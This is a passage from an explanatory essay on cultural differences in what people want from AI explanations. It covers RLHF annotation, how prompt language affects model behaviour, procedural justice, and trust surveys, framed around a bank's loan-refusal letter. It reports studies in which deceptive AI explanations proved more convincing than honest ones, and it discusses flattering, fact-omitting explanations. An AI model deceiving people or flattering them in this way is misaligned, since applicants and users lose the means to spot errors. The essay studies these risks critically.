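A later review of studies on explanations shows a similar pattern, but its data are no newer. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) examined 158 user studies from 2017 to 2022 on explanations for recommendations, such as films and products. Only 74 studies gave the participants' location. Twenty-four recruited in the United States and six in China, the next most common country. Among the 7,646 participants whose country the reviewers could identify, 44% lived in the United States.

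Of the 74 studies that recorded participants' location, only one tested whether it made a difference, though the others could have done so too. Its results suggested that location affected how much participants in France, Japan and the United States trusted the system's recommendations and, for the Japanese participants at least, how transparent the system seemed. One study of recommendations can't establish how people react to a refused loan.

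More recent research on trust in AI covers a wider range of countries. A 2025 tally lists 146 studies with participants in the United States, 121 in China and 50 in India. But explanations are a small part of this research. Of the 34 studies that examined explainability as a source of trust and could be placed on a continent, 14 were European, 13 North American and seven Asian. Samples within a country can still be narrow. For *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), researchers recruited chess players on Mechanical Turk, about 98% of whom identified as white.

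It is uncertain how much any of this affects the letter from the bank. User studies influence which methods researchers recommend, but a bank may choose feature attribution because the software is free or because its lawyers approve. Annotators' judgments influence the explanation more directly if the bank asks a language model to write the letter.

### How ratings train a language model

A language model learns its style of answering in stages. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

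1. Developers train a model on a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. At this stage it can continue a document, but it is not yet an assistant.
2. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They do this many thousands of times.
3. Developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
4. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

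The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This has the same form as the logit model Carroll and colleagues used for choices between AI systems. During training, the software looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

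Suppose a company trains a model to explain loan refusals. Explanation A lists the points the applicant gained and lost, and explanation B cites the bank's rule. Annotators in one country make 80% of the comparisons and choose A 65% of the time. Annotators in another country make the other 20% and choose A 35% of the time. In the pooled data, the share that favours A is

0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59

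The reward model therefore learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36. A language model that maximises this score will give everyone A, which matches the annotators' choices 65% of the time in the first country and 35% in the second, which had fewer annotators. If the company instead sent each country the letter its annotators chose more often, the match would be 65% in both.

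Developers usually reduce this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With the standard penalty, the odds of the model writing A rather than B are its original odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty. If the model originally wrote A and B equally often, it will write A 59% of the time when β is 1 and 97% of the time when β is 0.1. A strong penalty preserves some variety, but applicants in both countries receive the same mixture of A and B.

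Contrary to the example's assumption, the reward model may be able to distinguish the two countries, because its input includes the prompt as well as the answer. If the smaller group writes in Korean, the model can learn to score B higher for Korean prompts. Pooling should therefore do the most harm to people who share the majority's language but not its preferences. This might include an English-speaking applicant in Lagos or Mumbai.

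Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison also doesn't record why an annotator preferred an answer, or how strongly. An annotator might have chosen it for its list of points, its polite opening or its shorter sentences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to these training methods, warns that longer answers look more helpful to annotators, who sometimes prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. A model could therefore learn to give long, confident explanations even if no annotator had a view about what an explanation should contain.

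### Who the annotators are

Companies reveal little about the people who rate their models' answers. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the data have often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students in WEIRD societies. But OpenAI's account of one early model suggests that annotators' nationality may matter less than the instructions they receive.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with human feedback in 2022. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes its developers as saying they were aligning it to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The developers wrote the annotators' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, and tended to reject those who agreed less than 75% of the time. Applicants with a different idea of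 a good answer were therefore less likely to be hired, wherever they lived, and a more international group of annotators would have changed InstructGPT only as far as the instructions and screening allowed.

Some training data contain no new human judgments. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a public collection of about 796,000 comparisons. GPT-4 rated the answers in roughly 45% of them, including those in the largest part of the collection. Other parts come from paid annotators and from users of the discussion site Reddit. A model trained on this collection could pick up any preference GPT-4 acquired from its own annotators, and that model's developers would have no record of who those annotators were.

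Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces many human comparisons with a model's judgments based on a list of written principles. Under one principle, the model should choose the answer least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that this reduces many perspectives to a single prompt. They found only one attempt to let the public help write such principles, and all the participants were US citizens.

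Researchers have built more diverse datasets. The best known is PRISM, which records who gave each rating. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, recommends it for that reason. PRISM's 1,500 participants, in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models. But they were all English-speaking crowdworkers, so a health worker who speaks only Hindi could not have taken part. They included samples chosen to match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, and we can't tell much from the number of countries about how many people took part in each of the others.

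### How far annotators disagree

PRISM participants also described in their own words how an AI system should behave. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned, truthfulness was the most common at 49%, and it was the only value that more than a quarter of people asked for. By truthfulness, some participants meant claims with sources, some meant the opinions of experts, and some meant including unpopular views. Sorting the answers involved some guesswork, and two people who coded the same sample reached only moderate agreement. The difference between sources and experts matters for explanations because the same reply could satisfy someone who wants to check a source and disappoint someone who wants to know which expert supports it.

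People in different countries can also mean different things by the same word. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe another project, the Global AI Dialogues, in which people in several countries agreed that AI for education should be accessible. Participants in Nigeria took this to mean the quality of the output, while those in Japan and Germany thought of adapting it to the individual. If people interpret "explain your answer" just as differently, annotators could follow the same instruction faithfully and reward different things.

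Large disagreements also occur among people who share a language. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated how culturally appropriate a model's answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. In each of the 50 most disputed cases, at least one person gave a 1 and another gave a 5. The researchers picked these cases for their disagreement, so the sample doesn't show how common such disagreement is. Carelessness seems an unlikely cause, because the researchers checked how long the raters took and found no implausibly short times.

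In other datasets, carelessness or a lack of settled opinions may explain more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no firm view and make one up when asked. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. As in the four-country study by Carroll and colleagues, inconsistency could be mistaken for a difference between countries, for instance if annotators in one country are working in a second language.

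Annotators from different backgrounds can also agree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a study in which ten annotators judged each of a large set of everyday scenarios, choosing the better of two actions. Across some 23,000 judgments, people favoured actions that expressed a given trait at similar rates in all the demographic groups recorded. Choosing an action is a different task from choosing an explanation, but this result is a reason not to assume that every difference in background produces a difference in ratings.

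Little of this evidence concerns explanations. The participants in PRISM rated whole answers. DICES and D3CODE, two other datasets used to study disagreement, contain judgments by annotators from more than one country about whether text is unsafe or offensive. The large training collection combines ratings for helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness and coherence. That annotators' cultures have shaped how language models explain things is therefore an inference. It depends on two assumptions, that people's preferences about explanations affect how they rate other things and that those preferences differ between countries. The support for the second assumption is mostly the mixed evidence from psychology.

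### Does the language of the question matter?

Researchers have also given the models themselves psychological tests designed for people. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) report in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* that GPT-4 leaned towards a holistic cognitive style when prompted in Chinese and an analytic one when prompted in English. They found the same pattern in ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

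Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that Lu and colleagues gave each model the same tests 100 times in each language, resetting it between attempts. In one test, the models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how much personality and surroundings had caused it. They gave more weight to surroundings in Chinese and to personality in English. In another test, they judged an argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. The argument is logically valid but absurd, and the models were more likely to reject it in Chinese than in English.

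The models' advice also differed by language. When Lu and colleagues asked for advertising slogans for products such as insurance, the models recommended slogans about protecting the family more often in Chinese, and slogans about the customer's own peace of mind more often in English. Adding one sentence to the English prompts, telling the model that it was an average person born and living in China, made its answers resemble the Chinese ones.

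Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute these results. They tested eight newer models, including versions of GPT and ERNIE, on 30 stories about behaviour, compared with the 12 that Lu and colleagues used. Sun and Wang found no overall effect of language on whether the models blamed the person or the situation. GPT, ERNIE and Qwen answered differently in the two languages, but the other five models did not.

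Sun and Wang repeated the study with some changes. They had to write their own stories because the original ones were not public, and they asked the models to give reasons for their ratings. More importantly, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had already found that a very similar instruction made English answers look like Chinese ones, so it may have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Their results are better evidence that the effect is fragile than that it does not exist.

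A third team found an effect on explanations of behaviour, but it was tiny. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 why an employee kept arriving late. The models rated ten possible causes from 1 to 7, again 100 times in each language. One of the team, Kaiping Peng, had studied Chinese and American explanations of murders with Michael Morris in the 1990s.

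| Kind of cause | Average rating in Chinese | Average rating in English |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| Collective or situational | 3.05 | 2.93 |

The differences are in the same direction as in the research on people, but they are small, at 0.06 and 0.12 points. In both languages, the models rated individual causes more than a point and a half higher than the others. That gap depends partly on which ten causes were on the list, but a Chinese speaker who asked these models about the employee would still have received an explanation based mostly on individual causes. ERNIE's ratings of individual causes changed with the language, but GPT-4o's did not.

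The models' other answers don't show a consistent cognitive style. Hu and colleagues asked them which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. People with a holistic style tend to pair the seagull with the sky, while people with an analytic style tend to pair it with the dog. ERNIE chose more holistic pairs in English than in Chinese, the reverse of the expected pattern. GPT-4o, although made by an American company, chose more holistic pairs than ERNIE did.

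Hu and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings has hidden whatever cultural differences the models once had. They cite a test in which the models rated how often they would ideally like to have various feelings. In English, ERNIE gave calm, pleasant feelings the highest rating in all 100 attempts, which no group of people would do. The researchers interpret this as the cheerful manner of a service assistant. Their interpretation is plausible, but they did not test the same models before and after training on human ratings, so they can't say which stage of training produced the effect.

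Experiments with other tasks have had equally mixed results. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models described pictures more holistically in Japanese than in English, and that GPT-4o's Spanish descriptions resembled its English ones. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how models interpret words such as "this" and "that" from different people's points of view. Chinese speakers switched between viewpoints more easily than English speakers, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same answers in both languages, and its answers were closer to those of the English speakers.

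All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. None of the experiments asked a model to explain a machine's decision, or asked users whether they found the result satisfactory. A bank that uses a language model to write its letters might give slightly different reasons to customers who write in Chinese and in English, but nobody yet knows whether either group would notice. The bank's instructions to the model are likely to matter more. If one added sentence can move a model's English answers most of the way to its Chinese ones, an instruction to cite the rule or list the points may influence the letter more than the annotators did.

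## Do people want an explanation, or a person who answers for the decision?

An explanation only tells the applicant why the bank refused her. She may care more about giving her side of the story, having an employee look at her file again, or knowing that a regulator watches the bank. Nearly half the participants in Carroll and colleagues' four-country study gave significant weight only to responsibility, not to transparency or anything else. No experiment seems to have offered refused applicants in several countries a choice between reasons and a reviewer, so the evidence comes from studies of employees, airline passengers and players of a drone game, and from opinion polls.

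### Being denied a say

Psychologists call the fairness of how someone makes a decision, as distinct from the decision itself, procedural justice. People who get bad news often judge it by the procedure. *Culture and procedural fairness*, by Brockner, Chen and colleagues, cites earlier research in which whether the outcome was good or bad mattered less to people who thought the procedure was fair. Most of this research concerns "voice", the chance to give input before the decision.

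Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, tested whether having no say bothers people less in cultures with more power distance, where people more readily accept that some give orders and others follow. In the first of four studies, 136 business students in the United States and 118 in China imagined working for a company with a new manager. In one version the manager consulted the staff before deciding, and in another the manager made the decisions and then announced them. The students rated how committed they would feel to the company. The second study used a similar story with 183 other students in the United States and 114 in Mexico.

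| Participants and scale | Commitment without a say | Commitment with a say | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| China (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| United States (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexico (1 to 7) | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Students in all three countries were more committed when the manager consulted them. Those in China and Mexico minded less than those in the third country when they had no say, but the countries did not differ reliably when students had one.

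The pattern also appeared in real disputes. In the third study, 244 students in Germany and 206 in Hong Kong recalled a recent dispute with another person. The correlation between how much say they felt they had and how satisfied they were was 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong.

These effects are small, accounting for 1% to 4% of the variation in people's answers across the four studies. Brockner and colleagues also cite two studies from 1997 in which having a say mattered equally to people's sense of fairness whether their culture had more or less power distance. But the broader evidence supports a difference. In *Employee Justice Across Cultures* (2013), Shao, Rupp and colleagues combined 495 samples totaling over 190,000 employees in 32 countries and regions. Fair treatment was most strongly related to employees' reactions in countries with less power distance and more individualism,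 among other traits.

People within one country differ too. The fourth study covered 253 employees of one pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou, China. Among those who accepted hierarchy less, having a say correlated with commitment at 0.38 and with supervisors' ratings of their work at 0.21, but none of the correlations was above 0.08 among those who accepted it more. In *Relationship between organizational justice and employee work outcomes*, Lam, Schaubroeck and Aryee compared workers in different countries and found that a person's own acceptance of hierarchy changed the effects of perceived justice, while country and individualism did not.

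The labels "high" and "low" also exaggerate the contrast. The first study's questionnaire included the statement that people are "better off not questioning the decisions of those in authority". On a scale from 1 to 5, the Chinese students averaged 2.71 for such statements and the Americans 1.80. Since 3 is neutral, the Chinese students also disagreed on average, but less strongly.

People who accept hierarchy may look for fairness in consistent treatment rather than in having a say. *Voice or Consistency* compares the two because such people tend to prefer strictly organised structures. The bank's rule that everyone needs a score of 60 gives the applicant no say, but it assures her that the bank treats everyone alike. For some customers, the rule may therefore partly substitute for a hearing.

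### Reasons and apologies

The marketing study *Service Recovery and Fairness Perceptions in Collectivist and Individualist Contexts* (2004) found that an explanation for bad service improved both East Asian and American customers' perceptions of fairness, while compensation mattered more to the Americans.

*The impact of culture on consumers' perceptions of service recovery efforts* (2004) describes an experiment about poor service in a restaurant. Learning the cause made Americans less likely to commit the fundamental attribution error (blaming people's character and overlooking their circumstances), but it had little effect on how East Asians explained the failure. Perhaps the East Asians had already considered the circumstances. If they still appreciated an explanation, they may have valued the courtesy more than the information.

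A third experiment, *A cross-cultural comparison of perceived informational fairness with service failure explanations* (2011), presented 286 American and Taiwanese students with a flight delay. The airline offered an excuse, a justification, a reference to other customers or an apology. The American students thought the reference to other customers was fairer, and the Taiwanese students thought the apology was. This result fits poorly with the prediction that East Asians prefer externalist explanations, because some of the externalist explanations that Peters and Carman wrote also refer to other people.

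An apology does not explain why something happened, and it normally comes from someone who accepts responsibility. The bank's software can print "we are sorry", but the experiment did not test whether Taiwanese customers would find an apology fair if nobody accepted responsibility. A refused loan also differs from a late flight because the bank may have done nothing wrong, and an apology could make the applicant think it had.

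### Who is responsible for a machine's advice?

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) compared 302 people in India with 351 in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. About three quarters of the OECD group were in Europe. Participants played a game in which they operated a drone system, either to rescue people or to defend against terrorists. They had 30 seconds for each decision. A human expert advised them in one part of the game and an AI system in the other.

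Afterwards they rated how responsible each party was for the outcome, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). These averages come from the published statistical model.

| Party | India | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| The human expert | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| The AI system | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| The AI system's programmer | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| The AI system's seller | 4.7 | 3.6 |

The Indian participants held the AI system and everyone behind it more responsible, but felt no less responsible themselves. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist culture spread responsibility across everyone who contributed to an outcome. They also conclude that Indians held the human and the AI system equally responsible, although the human's rating is about 0.6 points higher in their model.

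The groups also differed in whose abilities they trusted more. Indian participants rated the human expert's capability at about 5.5 and the AI system's at 5.2, while OECD participants rated the human at 5.1 and the AI system at 5.7. Both groups considered the human more morally trustworthy.

As in the comparison of China with three Western countries, the groups came from different online platforms. The Indians were also older on average (35 against 25), fewer were women (24% against 58%), and far more had studied mathematics (81% against 36%). Adjusting for these and other characteristics only slightly reduced the gap in how much responsibility the groups assigned to the AI system, from 1.9 points to 1.7. But the Indian participants were workers on an American website, and the adjustment doesn't make them representative of India.

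If the same attitudes apply to loans, an applicant in Mumbai might expect an answer from the company that sold the bank its software as well as from Helen Marsh. It's far from certain that they do, because the participants judged decisions they had helped to make, not decisions others had made about them. The advisers also gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would accept having someone to hold responsible in place of an explanation.

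### Trust in regulators and human review

Large surveys cover many more countries, though in less depth. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Of the respondents, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if a human could correct, override or challenge its output, and 82% said the same if it was clear who was accountable when something went wrong.

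Those figures don't show that people prefer a person to an explanation, because explanations were not on the list. People also did not have to choose between the safeguards, which all scored between 82% and 86% except for a check by an independent third party, at 74%.

Gillespie and colleagues asked employees to choose how much say humans and AI should have in managers' decisions, such as those about hiring and promotion. The most popular answer, at 45%, was to leave three quarters of the decision to humans and a quarter to AI. Another 29% preferred an even split, 14% wanted no AI at all, and only 2% wanted AI alone to decide. Most employees therefore accepted AI's involvement as long as humans had at least an equal part.

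Views of regulation vary much more between countries. In Finland, 86% thought AI needed regulation, but only 23% thought the existing rules and safeguards were adequate. In India, 48% thought AI needed regulation, and 73% thought the existing ones were adequate.

These answers don't divide between East and West. Most people in Norway, Singapore, India and China had at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI, while half or more in Japan, Italy and the United States had little. Across the survey, 69% of people with high incomes thought the rules were adequate, compared with 28% of those with low incomes, so a national figure could depend a good deal on who answered.

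Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, a survey of 25 countries, about two thirds or more of Germans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. But in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, no more than a third of Germans thought the current rules were adequate. People can trust their government to write good rules and still believe it hasn't.

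Trust in one's own country to regulate AI ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, with a median of 55%. In most countries, this trust was higher among supporters of the governing party than among other people. An election could change it quickly, so it is a poor measure of culture, which changes more slowly.

Confidence in foreign regulators was generally lower. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports medians of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A lender that buys a model abroad may therefore reassure few customers by saying the model meets the rules of the seller's country.

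### Trusting more or expecting less?

Gillespie and colleagues found that confidence in institutions and safeguards predicted trust in AI far better than knowledge of AI did (0.62 against 0.11 on a common scale). This is weak evidence that people who trust institutions need less explanation. One of the questions about safeguards asked whether there were enough of them to make people feel comfortable with AI, which is close to asking whether they trust it. Most people also know little about the safeguards they are judging, since 83% were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their country.

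An applicant who doesn't ask the bank for reasons may trust it, or she may expect nothing from asking. The bank can't tell which from her silence. A short letter may be enough if she trusts the bank, but if she has given up, it will confirm her low opinion, and she needs an appeal that works.

The questionnaires on hierarchy can't distinguish respect for authority from fear of it. Someone could agree that people are better off not questioning authority because they respect it, or because they have seen others punished for questioning it.

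Another result from the first study by Brockner and colleagues supports the idea that trust matters. Some students read nothing about how the new manager made decisions. Asked whether the manager tried to involve them, the Americans in this group averaged 2.30 out of 5 and the Chinese 3.26. The Chinese students apparently expected more consultation from an unknown manager. Among students who read that the manager simply announced decisions, the Chinese averaged 2.90 and the Americans 1.60. The Chinese students may have been more generous to the manager, or they may have been used to managers who announce even less.

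The surveys suggest that trust does not replace the need for checks. If it did, people in trusting countries should care less about human review, accountability and similar safeguards. Yet in Nigeria, where 70% thought existing rules were adequate, 89% said such measures would increase their trust, the highest share along with Türkiye. Japan had the lowest share, at 69%, although only 23% of people there thought the rules were adequate.

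Japan fits the other reading better, since a promise of human review does little to reassure someone who doubts the institution making it. The comparison with Nigeria is rough, because Nigerians may agree with survey statements more readily than Japanese people do. But the health workers in rural India, most of whom trusted the jaundice app, still wanted explanations.

The bank could test whether refused applicants stayed silent out of trust or because they thought asking was pointless. It could offer all of them a free appeal and tell half of them how often reviewers reverse a refusal. Learning that the reversal rate is high should lead more applicants to appeal if they had thought asking was pointless, but should make little difference if they had stayed silent out of trust.

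### Will the reviewer overrule the machine?

Laws that require human review assume that the reviewer will reject the machine's output when it is wrong. In a bank, rejecting the output may also mean contradicting the manager who chose the system. A culture could make it harder to contradict a manager without making it harder to reject a machine's output, or the reverse.

Indians show little sign of deferring to machines more than people in OECD countries do. At the start of the drone game's defence scenario, OECD participants did not follow the AI system's advice in an estimated 49% of decisions, and Indian participants in 46%. By the last stage, the OECD figure had fallen to 36%, while the Indian figure was 47%. Both groups treated human advice in almost the same way as AI advice.

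However, the game could not measure appropriate reliance, because none of the advice was clearly wrong. The advisers recommended the option most likely to succeed half the time and the option with the best expected result the other half. A participant who ignored them and always chose one kind of option would have departed from their advice 50% of the time without catching a mistake.

Trust may make reviewers less careful. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, employees who trusted AI more at work examined its output less critically, while those who knew more about AI examined it more critically. The link with knowledge was stronger than the link with trust (0.41 against −0.24). People in emerging economies reported more trust in AI than people in advanced economies (57% against 39%) and more training in it (50% against 32%). These differences may have opposite effects on how carefully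 reviewers check AI output, so we can't confidently predict in which countries they will catch more errors.

Acceptance of hierarchy should matter more when a person would have to overrule a superior. In their second study, Brockner and colleagues asked whether people at lower levels should carry out requests from above without question. A loan officer who thinks they should may well approve whatever the head office's system recommends, even if she has the authority to reverse it. This is an inference from how people react to having no say, because none of the four studies gave anyone a superior to overrule. The drone game didn't either, since the advisers had no rank over the participants.

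An organisation can change what its staff regard as normal. Brockner and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students learned that it was usual to have input into their grades, and others learned that it was not. All the students belonged to the same culture, but those who believed input was usual reacted worse to having little of it. Similarly, a bank could make disagreement a normal part of the reviewer's job by asking her to record her own decision before she sees the score, and by having someone other than the system's owner assess her work. These arrangements might also help in Frankfurt, since officers there have managers to please too.

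The experiment with grades also suggests a risk for the bank. If the bank tells applicants that a person will reconsider their case, they will expect a real hearing. If the reviewer then only repeats the score, applicants may resent that more than they would have resented a refusal with no review.

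## Is an explanation that satisfies people a good explanation?

Suppose the bank tests several letters and finds that applicants in one country are most satisfied with the one that cites only the bank's 60-point rule. Whether the bank should send them that letter depends partly on how closely satisfaction follows accuracy. In several experiments, people were satisfied with explanations that were uninformative or wrong.

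### Satisfied and mistaken

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues showed that people will accept an uninformative reason if the inconvenience to them is small. Researchers now call such reasons "placebic". In 2019 Eiband and colleagues found a similar effect with software that recommended healthy choices. People trusted the software more when it gave reasons, and empty reasons raised their trust as much as real ones.

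Shymanski and colleagues tested how empty explanations affect people's decisions. Participants practised choosing when invented people should start drawing a US state pension, and saw the best answer after each attempt. One group also read empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 would bring the most money. Another read informative ones, such as that someone likely to live long gains from higher monthly payments. In a later test without help, choices were wrong by an average of 3.05 years after empty explanations, 2.87 after none and 2.52 after informative ones. Both kinds of explanation satisfied people equally, but two of the three satisfaction questions asked whether they had enjoyed working with the AI agent.

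Explanations can also make people accept wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 adults in the United States answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They first saw an AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

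| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Rating of the justification, right / wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 / 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 / 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 / 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 / 5.44 |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. But participants rated the explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically. Explanations also reduced the share who would have asked a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong. A follow-up question may be the only way for a refused applicant to discover that the bank has recorded something incorrectly.

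Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants also noticed some bad explanations. They agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with 70% when it contradicted itself.

A false explanation can persuade people more than an honest one. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people in the United States whether headlines and trivia statements were true. Participants then saw an AI system's verdict, with or without reasons, and could change their answers. Deceptive reasons changed their beliefs more than honest ones did, and doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. The reasons came from GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, but the researchers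 used only the better ones.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. When the AI system was wrong, they made the best decisions in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Other results are more encouraging. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), no explanation made users trust a classifier that was nearly always wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment where explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. What an explanation contains seems to matter. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of mind by 12%. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations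 prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile. It also reports that measures against over-reliance often leave users less satisfied.

People may also prefer one explanation but respond better to another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that participants did not consistently prefer explanations that compared an action with an alternative, but that these explanations increased their trust in a system that deserved it. Full explanations produced less trust than no explanation.

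Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found only a weak correlation between explainability and trust, about 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. They estimate that 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. Given their figures, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the setting. The analysis also can't show whether the trust was deserved.

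*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. It also argues that trust and distrust are not simply opposites. Someone can rely on a system and still watch it for mistakes, and this wariness protects people from wrong advice.

*A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh, 2024) reports on interviews with 255 people, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. It describes some Kenyan cattle herders who had good reason to be wary of an app that regularly labelled their lean Boran and Sahiwal cows undernourished. The app's picture of a cow of ideal weight resembled larger Western breeds. The herders needed to know which cows the app was comparing theirs with. An explanation better suited to their tastes might have persuaded them to treat healthy animals.

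### The case for adapting explanations

The bank explains its decisions so that applicants can understand and use the reasons. If most people in a country reject an explanation or can't follow it, the explanation has failed there, however accurate it is.

Okolo, in *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (2023), develops this view. Intercultural ethics, a term from Richard Evanoff, is the process by which people from different cultures negotiate the norms for dealing with one another. Okolo proposes four steps for developers of explainable AI:

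- Design explanations together with the people who will use them.
- Study what accountability, fairness, privacy and trust mean locally.
- Deal with differences of power, both between researchers and communities and within communities.
- Test explanations in real settings with local organisations.

Okolo proposes these steps but does not report a trial of them. They also leave open what to do if a community negotiates in good faith and accepts an explanation that hides the system's errors. The step about power matters here, because a letter that the heads of households approve may not serve the women who borrow.

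The experiments on misplaced trust count against maximising satisfaction, but supporters of adapting explanations to culture have a good reply. Every decision has many true explanations, and someone has to choose among them. The usual choices come from a field that has tested its explanations mostly on people in WEIRD societies, so a bank that refuses to adapt may be sending everyone a letter that suits people in those societies.

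### The case for giving everyone the same facts

Two applicants with the same figures who are refused under the same rule have the same interest in finding out whether the bank made a mistake. On this view, the bank owes them the same facts, whatever each would prefer to read. Adapting the content to each applicant makes three abuses more likely.

**Flattery.** A bank that rewrites its letters until customers like them may end up telling customers what they want to hear.

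A satisfying explanation can conceal information, because the person giving it and the person receiving it often want different things. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022), a medical app explains itself so that patients will trust it enough to follow its instructions, but patients want to know what is causing their symptoms. Similarly, a bank wants few complaints, and a satisfying letter that omits the applicant's figures would help prevent them. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people what they need to decide for themselves.

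Adapting explanations to a culture can stereotype the people in it. If a bank shortened its letters to all Chinese customers because most of the Chinese participants in Carroll and colleagues' study cared little about transparency, it would withhold information from many who want it. Well-meant adaptation carries the same risk. *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022) recommends that developers apply AI principles in Africa in light of Ubuntu, an ethic in which a person's humanity depends on relations with others. Yilma (2025) questions whether Ubuntu is a pan-African ethic, as most writers on the subject assume.

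The weakness of this view is that the same text does not inform everyone equally. A health worker who reads "95% confidence" as a temperature does not learn what an engineer would from the same words. Its defenders can reply that people should be equally able to work out the facts, even if the wording they receive differs. The bank may then translate the letter, simplify it or read it aloud, as long as the applicant can still find out what the figures were and how they affected the decision.

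A system can also fit its explanation to the person instead of their nationality. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI agent that adjusts its explanations to the user's expertise. Such an agent could omit inconvenient facts, so it would need a list of facts it must always convey.

Both sides therefore have to choose which facts to include. Supporters of adapting explanations to culture start from what people find useful and acceptable. Supporters of giving everyone the same facts can start from what a person would need to know to notice a mistake. That depends much less on culture, since a wrong starting date lowers an applicant's score by eight points in both Frankfurt and Seoul.

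### Should explicability have the same priority everywhere?

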